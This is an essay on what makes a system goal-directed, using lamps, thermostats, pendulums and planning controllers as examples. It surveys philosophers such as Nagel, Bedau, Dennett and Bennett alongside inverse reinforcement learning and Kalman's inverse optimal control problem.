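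The feedback lamp passes both tests. If someone draws the blinds and leaves the desk with 50 lux of daylight, the lamp adds 450. It reaches 500 lux whether it starts from full power or from zero. The lamp has only one means of getting there, whereas the planning controller can also move the blinds. But Nagel's wording requires either different paths or different starting points, and the lamp can start from different points.

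Suppose the trigger lamp's goal state is at least 500 lux on the desk. When a cloud cuts the daylight from 900 lux to 300, the lamp comes on and the desk gets 800. The desk has enough light whatever the sky is like, so the lamp is persistent with respect to changes in the sky. It fails when someone draws the blinds, because its photocell is outside them. But Nagel requires persistence only within limits, and every machine has limits, so ignoring the blinds doesn't stop the lamp from being goal-directed. On these tests, the two lamps differ in degree, by the number of disturbances they can handle.

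### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl also passes this test, because it rolls back to the bottom when pushed up any side. A *damped* pendulum, one that friction gradually slows, also returns to rest after a gust of wind. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the *equilibrium problem*.

The resemblance to the feedback lamp is exact in some conditions. The lamp's integral controller raises the power at a rate proportional to the shortfall. While the daylight is constant and the lamp is within its range, the light on the desk, E, therefore changes at the rate

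dE/dt = −k(E − 500),

where k is a constant that depends on the controller and the lamp. Now fill the bowl with syrup. Near the bottom, the force on the marble is proportional to its distance x from the lowest point, and in thick syrup its speed is proportional to the force:

dx/dt = −kx,

with a different k. If k is 0.1 per second in both cases, both errors halve about every seven seconds. A steady breeze would hold the marble slightly off centre, but the proportional dimmer also leaves an error, so that can't be the difference between having a goal and lacking one.

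Nagel denied that the marble has a goal, because nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would then have one and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that if returning to a steady state were enough, a broken machine would have the wrong goal. When an electrician crosses the feedback lamp's wires, the lamp goes to full power in daylight and returns there whenever someone turns it down by hand, so its goal would be 1,400 lux at eleven in the morning. Bedau also doesn't think it helps to say that a system has a goal only when people care about the state it returns to, because undiscovered organisms presumably have goals already, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom doesn't give the marble one.

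### Bedau's pendulums

Nagel thought that marbles and pendulums were too simple to have goals, so he added the condition that *independent* variables must govern the system, meaning that the value of one at a given moment does not restrict the values of the others. He didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries several readings and looks for a pendulum that satisfies each.

Requiring only two independent variables of any sort excludes the ideal pendulum, but it doesn't exclude Bedau's example of a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature. Gravity and temperature both affect its motion, and neither determines the other. Most real pendulums meet the requirement for similar reasons.

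Temperature does nothing to bring the bob back, but even two independent *restoring* forces, as with the kidneys and the muscles, do not seem to be enough for a goal. Bedau gives his pendulum a steel bob and puts a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the centre, and the pendulum still seems to have no goal. Requiring two such forces is also too strict for machines, because the feedback lamp can correct an error only by changing its own output.

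Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated rules out the magnetic pendulum as a goal-directed system, but it also rules out Nagel's own example, the body's regulation of water in the blood. The kidneys and the muscles each respond directly only to the blood's water level, and Bedau finds them no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

Another reading requires the deflecting forces to be independent of the restoring ones. A pendulum fails this requirement because the two balance, but they also balance in anything that corrects its errors well. Once the feedback lamp settles, it adds 500 − D lux, where D is the daylight level, so anyone who knows D can calculate the lamp's output.

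Nagel therefore made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. He had in mind James Watt's governor for steam engines, in which two balls on hinged arms spin faster as the engine speeds up, swing outward and reduce the steam. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The laws of nature alone therefore do not guarantee the balance, which also depends on how the parts are connected. Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl. If someone slices off its sides, the marble no longer rolls back, so the bowl's structure helps to produce the balance.

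Bedau also considers the proposal that a system has a goal only if the causal link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct. He responds with the example of a pendulum that hangs from a second pendulum in a gravity-free chamber, with its bob on a rubber band above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature. The causal connections are very indirect, but Bedau sees no more reason than before to say that the pendulum has a goal.

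The electromagnet could run on a battery inside the apparatus, so the 1943 requirement that a purposeful object supply its own energy also fails to exclude the pendulum. But none of Bedau's additions measures the bob's position. If a photocell tracked the bob and a circuit increased the magnet's current as the bob moved away from the centre, the pendulum would contain a feedback controller, and an engineer might well say that it holds the bob at the centre in the same sense that the feedback lamp holds 500 lux. Bedau says in a note that similar conclusions apply to definitions based on internal feedback loops, but the pendulums he describes mostly test definitions based on outward behaviour.

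### A lamp that serves nobody

Bedau's own explanation is that the marble's return to the bottom does nobody any good. To test this, he keeps the marble and bowl the same but imagines two cases in which somebody has a use for them. In one, they form an organ that a creature needs to keep its balance. In the other, people put the bowl on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. The marble moves just as before, but now its movement has a function and contributes to a goal.

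The creature and the people add a beneficiary to the system, not just more complexity. Bedau argues that complexity alone would not supply a goal, since a solar system with many planets, rings and moons could also contain a simple equilibrium system without either one acquiring a goal.

He uses "good for" to mean promoting the interests of something that can be better or worse off, whatever anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A steady flow of water also keeps the whirlpool in a draining bath going, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. A lamp presumably has no interests either, so if its behaviour is good for anything, it must be good for something else.

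If the person at the desk goes home on Friday, the feedback lamp holds 500 lux on the empty desk all weekend and benefits nobody. It still meets Bedau's condition, because he allows that an appropriate person may merely have believed or intended the system to be of value, and the installer did. The same would be true if the lamp ran on a solar panel for years after everyone had abandoned the building. To remove value altogether, we have to remove the installer too. Suppose a landslip in a scrapyard happens to connect a photocell, a circuit and a lamp so that they hold 500 lux on a patch of bare concrete. This lamp is persistent and plastic, and its circuit could match the office lamp's part for part, but by Bedau's condition it has no goal.

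A night watchman then finds the lamp and starts to read under it. The lamp now benefits somebody, although its circuit has not changed. Bedau can accept this, since he accepted the same thing about the bowl. An engineer may find it odd, because the watchman's arrival does not change the explanation of why the lamp brightens at dusk.

The value condition also doesn't distinguish the trigger lamp from the feedback lamp. Both give the person at the desk enough light to read by, and an installer intended both to do so. A knee jerk may also be good for the person who has it. Bedau presents value as necessary but not sufficient, so even if he is right about the marble, something other than value must distinguish a reflex from an action for a purpose.

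### Fields and inner representations

The biologist Daniel McShea looks for that difference in physical structure. In *Machine wanting* (2013) he argues that every goal-directed system consists of a smaller entity moving within a larger field that directs it. The entity also moves partly independently of the field, so it can stray and return, which produces persistence and plasticity. Grey Walter's tortoise, a small robot in a room full of light, fits this description well. The feedback lamp doesn't move, but *Machine wanting* allows the containment to be virtual, so the lamp's brightness might count as the entity, straying and returning within a range of possible settings.

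McShea's argument gives less support for calling the planning controller goal-directed. He holds that wants and preferences are physical things or events and that pure logic cannot produce them, so a machine that only performed logic would never be goal-directed, even if it stored a description of success. But his account doesn't obviously solve the equilibrium problem, because the marble seems to fit it too. The marble is a small thing directed by a larger gravitational field, and it returns after straying.

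Okasha thinks attempts to define goals by a system's behaviour have arguably failed, and the marble is only one of his reasons. Behaviour doesn't single out one outcome as the goal, and a behavioural definition can't explain how a salmon can have the goal of reaching its native stream when the stream has dried up. He also questions Nagel's starting examples. A tadpole's development, a salmon's migration and the running of an engine may have little in common except that they remind people of someone pursuing an aim.

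He argues that if goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world, the systems that have it must have something internal in common. His best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. In one version, the system compares this representation with its actual state and changes that state to match. This would account for the salmon and for the aircraft heading for the flooded runway, since a representation can outlast the thing it represents.

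The feedback lamp fits this version closely, if its stored set point counts as a representation of 500 lux on the desk. The trigger lamp also stores a number and compares it with a reading, but its output doesn't alter the daylight it measures. The marble has no separate record of where the bottom is. Watt's governor is harder to place. The speed it maintains depends on the weight of the balls and the way the arms connect to the valve, and no part stores that speed separately. If that arrangement represents a speed, it is not obvious why the curve of the bowl doesn't represent the bottom.

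## When a goal explains more than a mechanism does

If a stored set point represents a brightness, something must make it a representation. Okasha uses the inner representation to explain the behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) reverses this order in *True Believers*, arguing that we first find we can predict an object by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires, and only then interpret some of its internal states as representations.

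### Treating a machine as rational

Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume it will work as its designer intended. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do if someone filled it with liquid helium. Dennett had written in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that people mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer does nothing because it isn't plugged in.

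The third way is the *intentional stance*. (Philosophers call a mental state intentional if it is about something, as beliefs and desires are.) We assume the thing is rational, work out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

A visitor can predict what the planning controller will do from what it believes and wants. After the noon message, the controller believes that a reflection will reach the desk at three. It wants less glare for the person there, so it will start the blinds early enough to close them by three. To reach the same prediction from the design stance, the visitor would have to study the room model and repeat the controller's calculations.

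An *intentional system* is anything for which this method gives many reliable predictions of behaviour. Dennett holds that being such a system is all it takes to have beliefs. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but this predicts only that the lectern will stay put, which everybody already knew.

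This definition seems to make beliefs depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who understands a thermostat can predict what it will do without referring to its "beliefs", and Martians who could predict people particle by particle could do the same with us. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, yet fail to see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is a fact about the object.

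### What a thermostat believes

Dennett applies the intentional stance even to a thermostat, though he calls it about the most degenerate case that could still be interesting. We might say that it believes the room is too cold or too hot, or that the boiler is on or off, though it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other parts, so its states are barely about temperature.

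Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, until the way it works fits almost nothing except the temperature of this room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" on the way from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents its surroundings.

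The feedback lamp is near the start of this series. If someone replaced its photocell with a float and its lamp with a pump, the same circuit would keep a tank filled to a constant level. The planning controller's camera, message input and model of the room would be of little use for that task. On Dennett's account, the difference between the lamp and the controller is large, but it is only a difference of degree.

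In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy also defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Whether it is *useful* is a separate question, which depends on whether it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

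McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves the heat alone. McCarthy gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. He concedes that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. But these beliefs are much the same for all possible thermostats, even though the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary.

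Ascribing beliefs to a device can also help people repair it. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it had failed. He wrote that a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded and would adapt. The planning controller does this when it turns the screen because the lamp has jammed.

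McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, even though a car is more complex than a thermostat, so complexity is not his test. His best theoretical reason for ascribing a goal to a thermostat concerns what many different thermostats have in common. It does not show that the goal explains anything about a particular thermostat that its wiring does not explain.

### The unity condition

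The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sided with Dennett but thought he attributed beliefs and desires to too many things. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett asks why we shouldn't always explain an animal's movements by chemistry, since chemistry rests on wider, deeper and more precise principles than talk of beliefs and desires. One reason is that we may not know the chemistry, but Bennett wanted a better one. He answers that a goal can group together events that share no mechanism.

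Under a requirement called the *unity condition*, a goal explanation is genuine only if it covers a class of a system's inputs and outputs that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. The goal explanation is that, on each occasion, the system acted as it did because it thought this was the way to get a certain kind of result.

A goal explains no more about a thermostat's behaviour than its mechanism does. We can say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70. The second description covers the same behaviour without treating 68 as a goal. Bennett concludes that the goal account of the thermostat is false, though it may be instructive for philosophers.

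A chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, apparently because it wants to eat the fly and thinks this is the way to do it. Suppose biologists found one fairly simple mechanism, in which the fly's nearness releases the tongue and the fly's position sets its direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes this response as evidence for his condition.

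Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, extends the complaint about thermostats to a vending machine that Dennett had used. The philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and had compared the second state to a desire for a nickel. Bennett points out that the machine never does anything *in order to* get a nickel; it waits for somebody to put one in. A thermostat comes closer to acting for a goal, since it closes its switch and thereby warms the room, even though the goal adds nothing to the explanation.

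### Kinds of input and kinds of output

Whether a goal explains more than a mechanism does depends on what counts as one mechanistic generalisation. For Bennett, it links one *sensory* kind of input to one *motor* kind of output. A sensory kind is defined by the intrinsic character of the input, such as a particular smell, and a motor kind by the movement itself. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them toward its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. This may feed the creature, but the rule linking the chemical to the movement already covers every case. In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett calls such a rival to a goal explanation a "killjoy".

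An *evidential* kind groups inputs by what they indicate. The smell of a rabbit, the sound of one and the sight of a burrow may have nothing in common except that each is evidence of available food. An *instrumental* kind groups outputs by their likely result. Running, digging and keeping still, for example, can all be ways of getting a rabbit. A goal explanation is appropriate when the inputs have in common only what they indicate. Varied outputs strengthen the case, but Bennett doesn't require them.

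The inputs must vary for the system itself, not only for us. Several situations might seem to us to have nothing in common except that another animal is frightened. But if the animal we are studying detects the same characteristic smell in all of them, its inputs are all of one sensory kind.

Bennett also has to allow for mistakes, since an animal sometimes hunts where there is no food. He therefore requires only that each situation resemble, as far as the animal can tell, those in which it could get food. The planning aircraft heading for the flooded runway meets this requirement because its instruments and map give it the same information they would if the runway were still there.

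### The lamps and the aircraft

The trigger lamp fails the unity condition because its input is always the brightness at the photocell and its output is always the position of one switch. The rule "on below 500 lux, off above" describes everything it does.

The feedback lamp fails too, although it passed the engineers' test. It copes with clouds, drawn blinds and an ageing bulb, but all of them reach the circuit as a change in one reading. The power rises while the reading is below 500 and falls while it is above, and this one rule covers all the lamp's responses to them. The rule does include the number 500, whereas 68 disappeared from Bennett's rule for the thermostat, but 500 is there as a number that the circuit compares with a reading. The rule is just as accurate for somebody who doesn't know what the light is for.

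The planning controller is different, as three occasions show.

| Occasion | What reaches the controller | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight grows in the morning | A rising reading from the desk sensor | Dims the lamp |
| The lamp jams at full power | A reading that stays high after the command to dim | Turns the screen |
| Someone predicts a reflection | A message at noon | Starts the blinds just before three |

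For this machine, a text message and a light reading are different kinds of sensory input, and dimming a lamp and turning a screen are different kinds of motor output. But on each occasion, the controller had evidence that it could reduce glare for the person at the desk, and it did so.

The same method helps decide which goal to attribute. Bennett asks whether a monkey that gives a leopard warning wants the others to believe a leopard is nearby or only wants them to climb a tree. He looks for the least sophisticated description that fits every occasion when the monkey calls. If it also calls when the others are already in the trees, "getting them to climb" no longer fits, but "getting them to be in a tree" still does, and he would prefer that to a goal about beliefs. With the planning controller, "a darker room" would fit the dimming and the blinds but not the turning of the screen, which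 doesn't darken the room, so we need "less glare".

The rule-following aircraft's response to fog fails in the same way as the trigger lamp. But its fog rule and its heading control share little except that both help it to reach the airfield safely, so the goal explains slightly more than the mechanisms do. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree. A goal satisfies it best when it covers thousands of mechanisms and poorly when it covers a few, so the rule-following aircraft is near the bottom of the scale and the planning aircraft is much higher. A forecast, a storm in clear air or a ban on right turns may lead the planning aircraft to change its route before take-off, climb, wait or turn left. These responses are alike in that each seems likely to end in a safe landing.

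### Objections from Davidson and Peacocke

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought Bennett had implied that a discovery could make an animal lose its beliefs and desires. On that reading, if we explained an animal's hunting by a goal and a physiologist later found a single mechanism behind it, the animal would no longer have the goal. Bennett replies that Davidson misunderstood him. Whether the goal explanation is right depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. If there is one, the goal explanation was wrong even before the physiologist found it.

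Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's view, a creature with only one way of catching flies would not have the goal of catching them. Bennett replies that this depends on what "one way" means. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he agrees that it lacks the goal, and says he would think worse of his theory if it credited such a creature with wants. But if it makes one kind of movement in response to many different clues, it does have the goal on his view, because the clues do not all belong to one sensory kind.

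This is a reasonable answer to Peacocke, but it rests on intuitions that not everyone shares. Someone who thinks that the chameleon wants the fly may still think so after learning how the tongue works. Bennett's earlier argument is stronger. He argues that an explanation by goals is justified alongside a mechanistic one only if it groups events that the mechanistic one does not.

Bennett also considers a sceptic who says that we know too little about nervous systems to rule out a single hidden mechanism. Bennett thinks the variety of an animal's behaviour is enough evidence against this idea. If an animal runs, climbs, digs, swims and keeps quiet to get food, guided by many different sights, smells and sounds, it is very unlikely that one mechanism produces all of this behaviour.

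### Is a planner a single mechanism?

The sceptic has a better case with the planning controller. All of its behaviour comes from one short procedure, which scores every combination of settings and carries out the one with the lowest score. A programmer could describe this as arithmetic, without mentioning glare, beliefs or desires, and the description would cover every row of the table. Bennett denied that the thermostat has a goal because a single kind of causal chain, describable without such concepts, explains everything it does. By that wording, the planner seems to lack a goal too.

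Bennett could reply that the arithmetic does not meet his definition of a mechanistic generalisation, which has to link one sensory kind to one motor kind. The arithmetic links a message to the blinds and a light reading to the dimmer. It is also too general, because the planning aircraft picks the option with the lowest score too, so the same description covers both dimming a lamp and flying round a storm. To pick out the behaviour that reduces glare, we have to add that the scores stand for glare at this desk, and then we are referring to the goal again.

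The sceptic could instead add the room model as a list of numbers, without saying what they stand for. Bennett allows a single mechanism to have a few adjustable settings, such as the chameleon's setting for the fly's position. A small room with one lamp and one set of blinds might need only a few dozen numbers, and it isn't clear whether that counts as "a few". The planning aircraft has a map, weather reports and a model of its own flight, so it is harder to treat all its information as settings.

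Bennett's discussion of Descartes suggests another answer. Descartes argued that no machine could match a human being in every situation, because reason is a "universal instrument" while a machine needs a separate arrangement of its organs for each kind of action. Bennett agrees that a physical system needs a distinct mechanism for each distinct link between situation and action, but adds that two mechanisms can share most of their matter. A universal instrument is then a large collection of particular ones. Counted this way, the route from the message to the blinds and the route from the desk sensor to the dimmer are two mechanisms, even though they share a processor.

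Bennett suggests that our concepts of belief and desire may require some overlap between the routes that serve one goal. This requirement would favour the planner over a trigger lamp to which an engineer has added a separate rule, sensor and motor for each of the six changes. Without it, the lamp has a better claim than the planner to satisfy the unity condition, because it plainly contains several mechanisms with only a goal in common.

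### When the goal supports a prediction

A true generalisation can group events without explaining them. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. It is then true that Joe hates every city he knows with a ward system, but this explains none of the hatreds and gives no reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, a machine might contain many mechanisms that happen to reduce glare. We could say that its goal is to reduce glare, but we could not use that goal to predict what it would do in a new situation.

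The mechanisms must therefore be there *because* they serve the goal. Evolution can do this by preserving mechanisms that get an animal its food, and a designer can do it by choosing mechanisms for their results. Bennett accepts that an animal with a rich set of fixed instincts, and no ability to learn, could have goals for this reason. He should then accept the same of the chip that stores the planning controller's choices, since an engineer selected every line on it to reduce glare. Someone who has seen a hundred of its responses has reason to expect that the next will reduce glare too. A hundred good responses from a chip that held the same list by accident would give no such reason, as with forty of Joe's cities.

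Bennett's other basis for prediction is learning, which is also the basis of Fred Dretske's account of beliefs and desires. Bennett imagines an animal that acquires a new goal, and all the mechanisms for pursuing it, through a freak set of mutations. If the animal can also learn from experience, we can expect it to pursue the goal in ways we have not yet seen. The same would be true of the planning controller, even if chance had assembled it. Anyone who knew its goal and that it could learn could have predicted that it would recover from crossed wires, whereas either chip would keep sending "dim" and brightening the lamp.

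## Whether any reflex can be redescribed as pursuing a goal

On Bennett's view, the chip whose list contains the planning controller's choices by accident does not have the goal of reducing glare. But the chip perfectly serves another goal, which is to do what its list prescribes in every situation. Similar goals fit the trigger lamp, the marble in its bowl and a brick. If every object perfectly serves some goal, saying that a machine acts for a goal doesn't distinguish it from anything else, and a reflex is just an action whose goal nobody has stated.

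### A goal that fits anything

In *reinforcement learning*, where machines learn by trial and error to collect reward, a goal takes the form of a *reward function*. This gives a number for each action in each situation, and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy collects more reward in the long run. For any policy π, we can define the reward function

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise,

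where s is the situation and a is the action. For the trigger lamp, R_π gives a point whenever the lamp is on while the photocell reads below 500 lux, or off while it reads above. The lamp never misses a point. Neither does the brick, which gets one for every moment in which it does nothing.

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits every machine too. Every policy then collects the same total, so every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* points out. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and the zero function is always one of them. They were studying *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, so they needed a way to choose among these functions.

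Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) report in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the early methods looked for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This excludes the zero function, whose margin is always zero, but not R_π if the reward may depend on the action itself, because every departure from the policy then loses a point.

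Requiring a perfect fit makes the problem worse because it tends to leave only trivial goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that real agents are never exactly optimal for any nontrivial reward function. An aircraft whose route takes three seconds longer than the best one is optimal for flying that exact route, but not for landing safely and soon. The paper suggests counting policies that come close to the optimum and giving more weight to simple reward functions, such as those that are zero in most situations. R_π does badly by that measure because it needs an entry for every situation.

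### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple goals is not enough to solve this problem. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Because people make mistakes, an observer has to infer both a reward function and a decision procedure, which turns the reward function into a policy. They call this procedure a planner, even when it plans nothing. For example, someone who wants to be on time but always underestimates the traffic has an ordinary goal and a biased procedure.

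The observer sees only the policy, which is compatible with any reward function, because the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy might ignore the reward function and produce the observed policy regardless. The trigger lamp could therefore have the goal of keeping the desk dark and be very bad at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. Given any procedure and reward function that together yield the observed policy, a very short extra program recovers the policy by applying the procedure to the reward function, so no such combination can be much simpler than the policy itself. Another very short program turns the policy into a silly combination, such as R_π with the procedure "take the action with the highest immediate reward", or the zero function with a procedure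 that ignores it and follows the policy. These silly combinations are therefore always among the simplest that yield the policy.

Simplicity also does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. We would say that the planning controller scores each setting for glare and picks the one with the lowest score. We could also say that it wants as much glare as possible and always picks the setting it likes least. The second description predicts the same behaviour and needs only two extra minus signs, one in the reward function and one in the procedure.

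The sensible description of the planning controller is also short. The shortest way to write down R_π for this machine may even be to describe the room model, the glare score and the search, then add a point for taking the action they produce. In that case, nearly all the content of the trivial goal comes from the real one. Still, the two descriptions differ so little in length that simplicity gives no firm reason to choose between them.

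Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the sensible description of a human is the longer one, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture gives little reason to expect the same of a lamp controller that has no such biases.

The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the sensible combination. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language that can express the few operations in their proof briefly, as ordinary languages can. This seems fair, because the invented language would only build the observer's preference into its vocabulary. They conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share *normative assumptions* that they cannot have learned from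 behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

One such assumption, made in *maximum entropy* models, is that an agent chooses each action with a probability that rises with the action's value. An agent with a zero reward would then act at random. If the trigger lamp were such an agent, the chance that it would be off on all of 50 bright mornings would be about one in 10¹⁵. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the example of a constant reward function gives the false impression that a reward can never be identified.

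Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a stronger result for models of this kind. An observer can recover an agent's reward function, up to an added constant, by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors, which set how much less a later reward is worth. But the observer has to assume from the start that the machine pursues some reward, if slightly erratically, so the result leaves open whether the trigger lamp has a goal.

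### Kalman's inverse problem

Control engineers had met the same problem decades earlier. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which cost functions, if any, a given feedback law minimises. He considered only linear systems with a single control and cost functions built from squared errors and squared control effort. Some controllers that work well minimise no cost function of this kind.

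A system with one variable is enough to see this. Let x be an error, such as the angle by which an aircraft's nose has strayed from where the autopilot should hold it, and let u be the correction:

dx/dt = ax + bu

u = −kx

Here a is the rate at which the error grows by itself (or shrinks, if a is negative), b is the strength of the correction's effect, and k is the gain. The cost is the total over time of

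qx² + u²,

where q is the weight of error relative to effort. The lowest possible cost from a starting error x is Px² for some number P. The best gain is k = bP, and P satisfies b²P² − 2aP = q. Usually an engineer chooses q and solves for k. To go backwards, we put P = k/b into the equation and get

q = k² − 2ak/b.

Suppose a and b are both 1, so the nose swings further away unless something corrects it. Any gain above 1 brings it back. A gain of 3 is optimal for q = 3, but a gain of 1.5 would need q = −0.75. A negative weight counts error as a benefit, so letting the nose swing away would score better than correcting it.

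The totals for a starting error of 1 show what is wrong with the lower gain:

| Gain | Total squared error | Total squared effort |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A gain of 2 produces less error and uses less effort than a gain of 1.5, because the weaker correction lets the error linger and the controller has to keep correcting it. Nobody who wanted to reduce error, effort or any mixture of the two would choose 1.5.

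Kalman found a general test for such laws. If we cut the loop at one point and send in a signal, the *return difference* is the signal we sent minus the one that comes back. For the proportional dimmer this is 1 + cK, the number by which the loop divided every change in daylight. Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some cost of his kind if and only if the size of the return difference is at least one at every frequency. With a gain of 3, the size is 2 for a constant signal and falls toward 1 for very fast ones, so the law passes. A gain of 1.5 fails because the size is only 0.5 for a constant signal.

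So it is false that every controller serves some goal perfectly, as long as the goals are costs of Kalman's kind. If we allow a few more, it becomes true again. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback law that depends only on the present state is optimal if the cost may include a product of x and u. For a gain of 1.5, one such cost is

(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3ux + 2.25x².

This is zero when u = −1.5x and positive otherwise, so it penalises any departure from what the controller already does. It is R_π in an engineer's notation. Kreindler and Jameson add that if the cost function may also include the control's rate of change, every sufficiently smooth linear feedback and feedforward system is optimal for some cost function.

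Kalman's restriction also admits systems that many people would want to exclude. In the feedback lamp, x is the difference between the light on the desk and 500 lux, and u is the rate at which the circuit changes the light. While the daylight is constant, a = 0 and b = 1, so q = k². With k at 0.1 per second, the lamp is optimal for q = 0.01. The marble in syrup obeys the same equation, so it is optimal for the same cost function if we treat its speed as the correction. An engineer may reasonably object that nothing in the bowl selects the speed, but that objection comes from examining the bowl rather than the equation. Somebody has to decide which part of a system is the controller before asking what it optimises.

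### Comparing devices with goal-seekers

We could also ask whether a goal fits the behaviour better than a rule does, rather than just whether some goal fits. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this comparison into a calculation, based on Dennett's idea that ascribing goals is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. They describe a *device* directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by a goal, from which they work out what it would do in its environment.

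An observer begins with many possible devices and many possible agents, each with a weight. M_d is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices, and M_g is its probability averaged over all the agents. If both kinds of description start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The weights must sum to one, so adding a goal to the list now leaves less weight for the others.

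Orseau and colleagues suggest that the simple thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. On this account, a purely reactive machine can be a clear case of an agent.

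The researchers tested the method on a triangle in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter decides how the triangle moves. The observer models a device as a rule table that gives a move for each *context*, which is the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. With 24 contexts and four moves, there are about 280 trillion possible tables. The observer models an agent as wanting to reach one of the four balloons and making a best move at each step, apart from errors at an unknown rate.

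For the devices, the formula is a product over the contexts c:

M_d = ∏ (A − 1)! × T_{c,1}! × … × T_{c,A}! / (T_c + A − 1)!

A is the number of possible moves, T_c is how often the triangle was in context c, and T_{c,i} is how often it then made move i. For an agent with goal g, if each step has exactly one best move, the probability is

π_g = (1 / (A − 1))^(T − T₊) × 1 / (T + 1) × 1 / C(T, T₊),

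where T is the number of steps, T₊ is how many of them were best moves for that goal, and C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose T₊ steps out of T. Neither formula contains an error rate, because the researchers averaged over all possible rates. M_g is the average of π_g over the four goals.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, all of them best moves for the magenta balloon. That goal gives the path a probability of 1/11. It has a quarter of the weight and the other three goals add almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/44, or 0.023. For the devices, M_d depends on how varied the path was. If all ten steps shared one context and one move, M_d is 3! × 10! / 13!, or 0.0035. If five contexts came up twice each, and the triangle repeated its move each time a context recurred, every context contributes 3! × 2! / 5!, or 0.1, and M_d is 0.00001. The probability that the triangle is an agent is about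 0.87 for the repetitive path and above 0.999 for the varied one. It is higher for the varied path because one goal covers all five reactions, while a rule table needs a separate entry for each.

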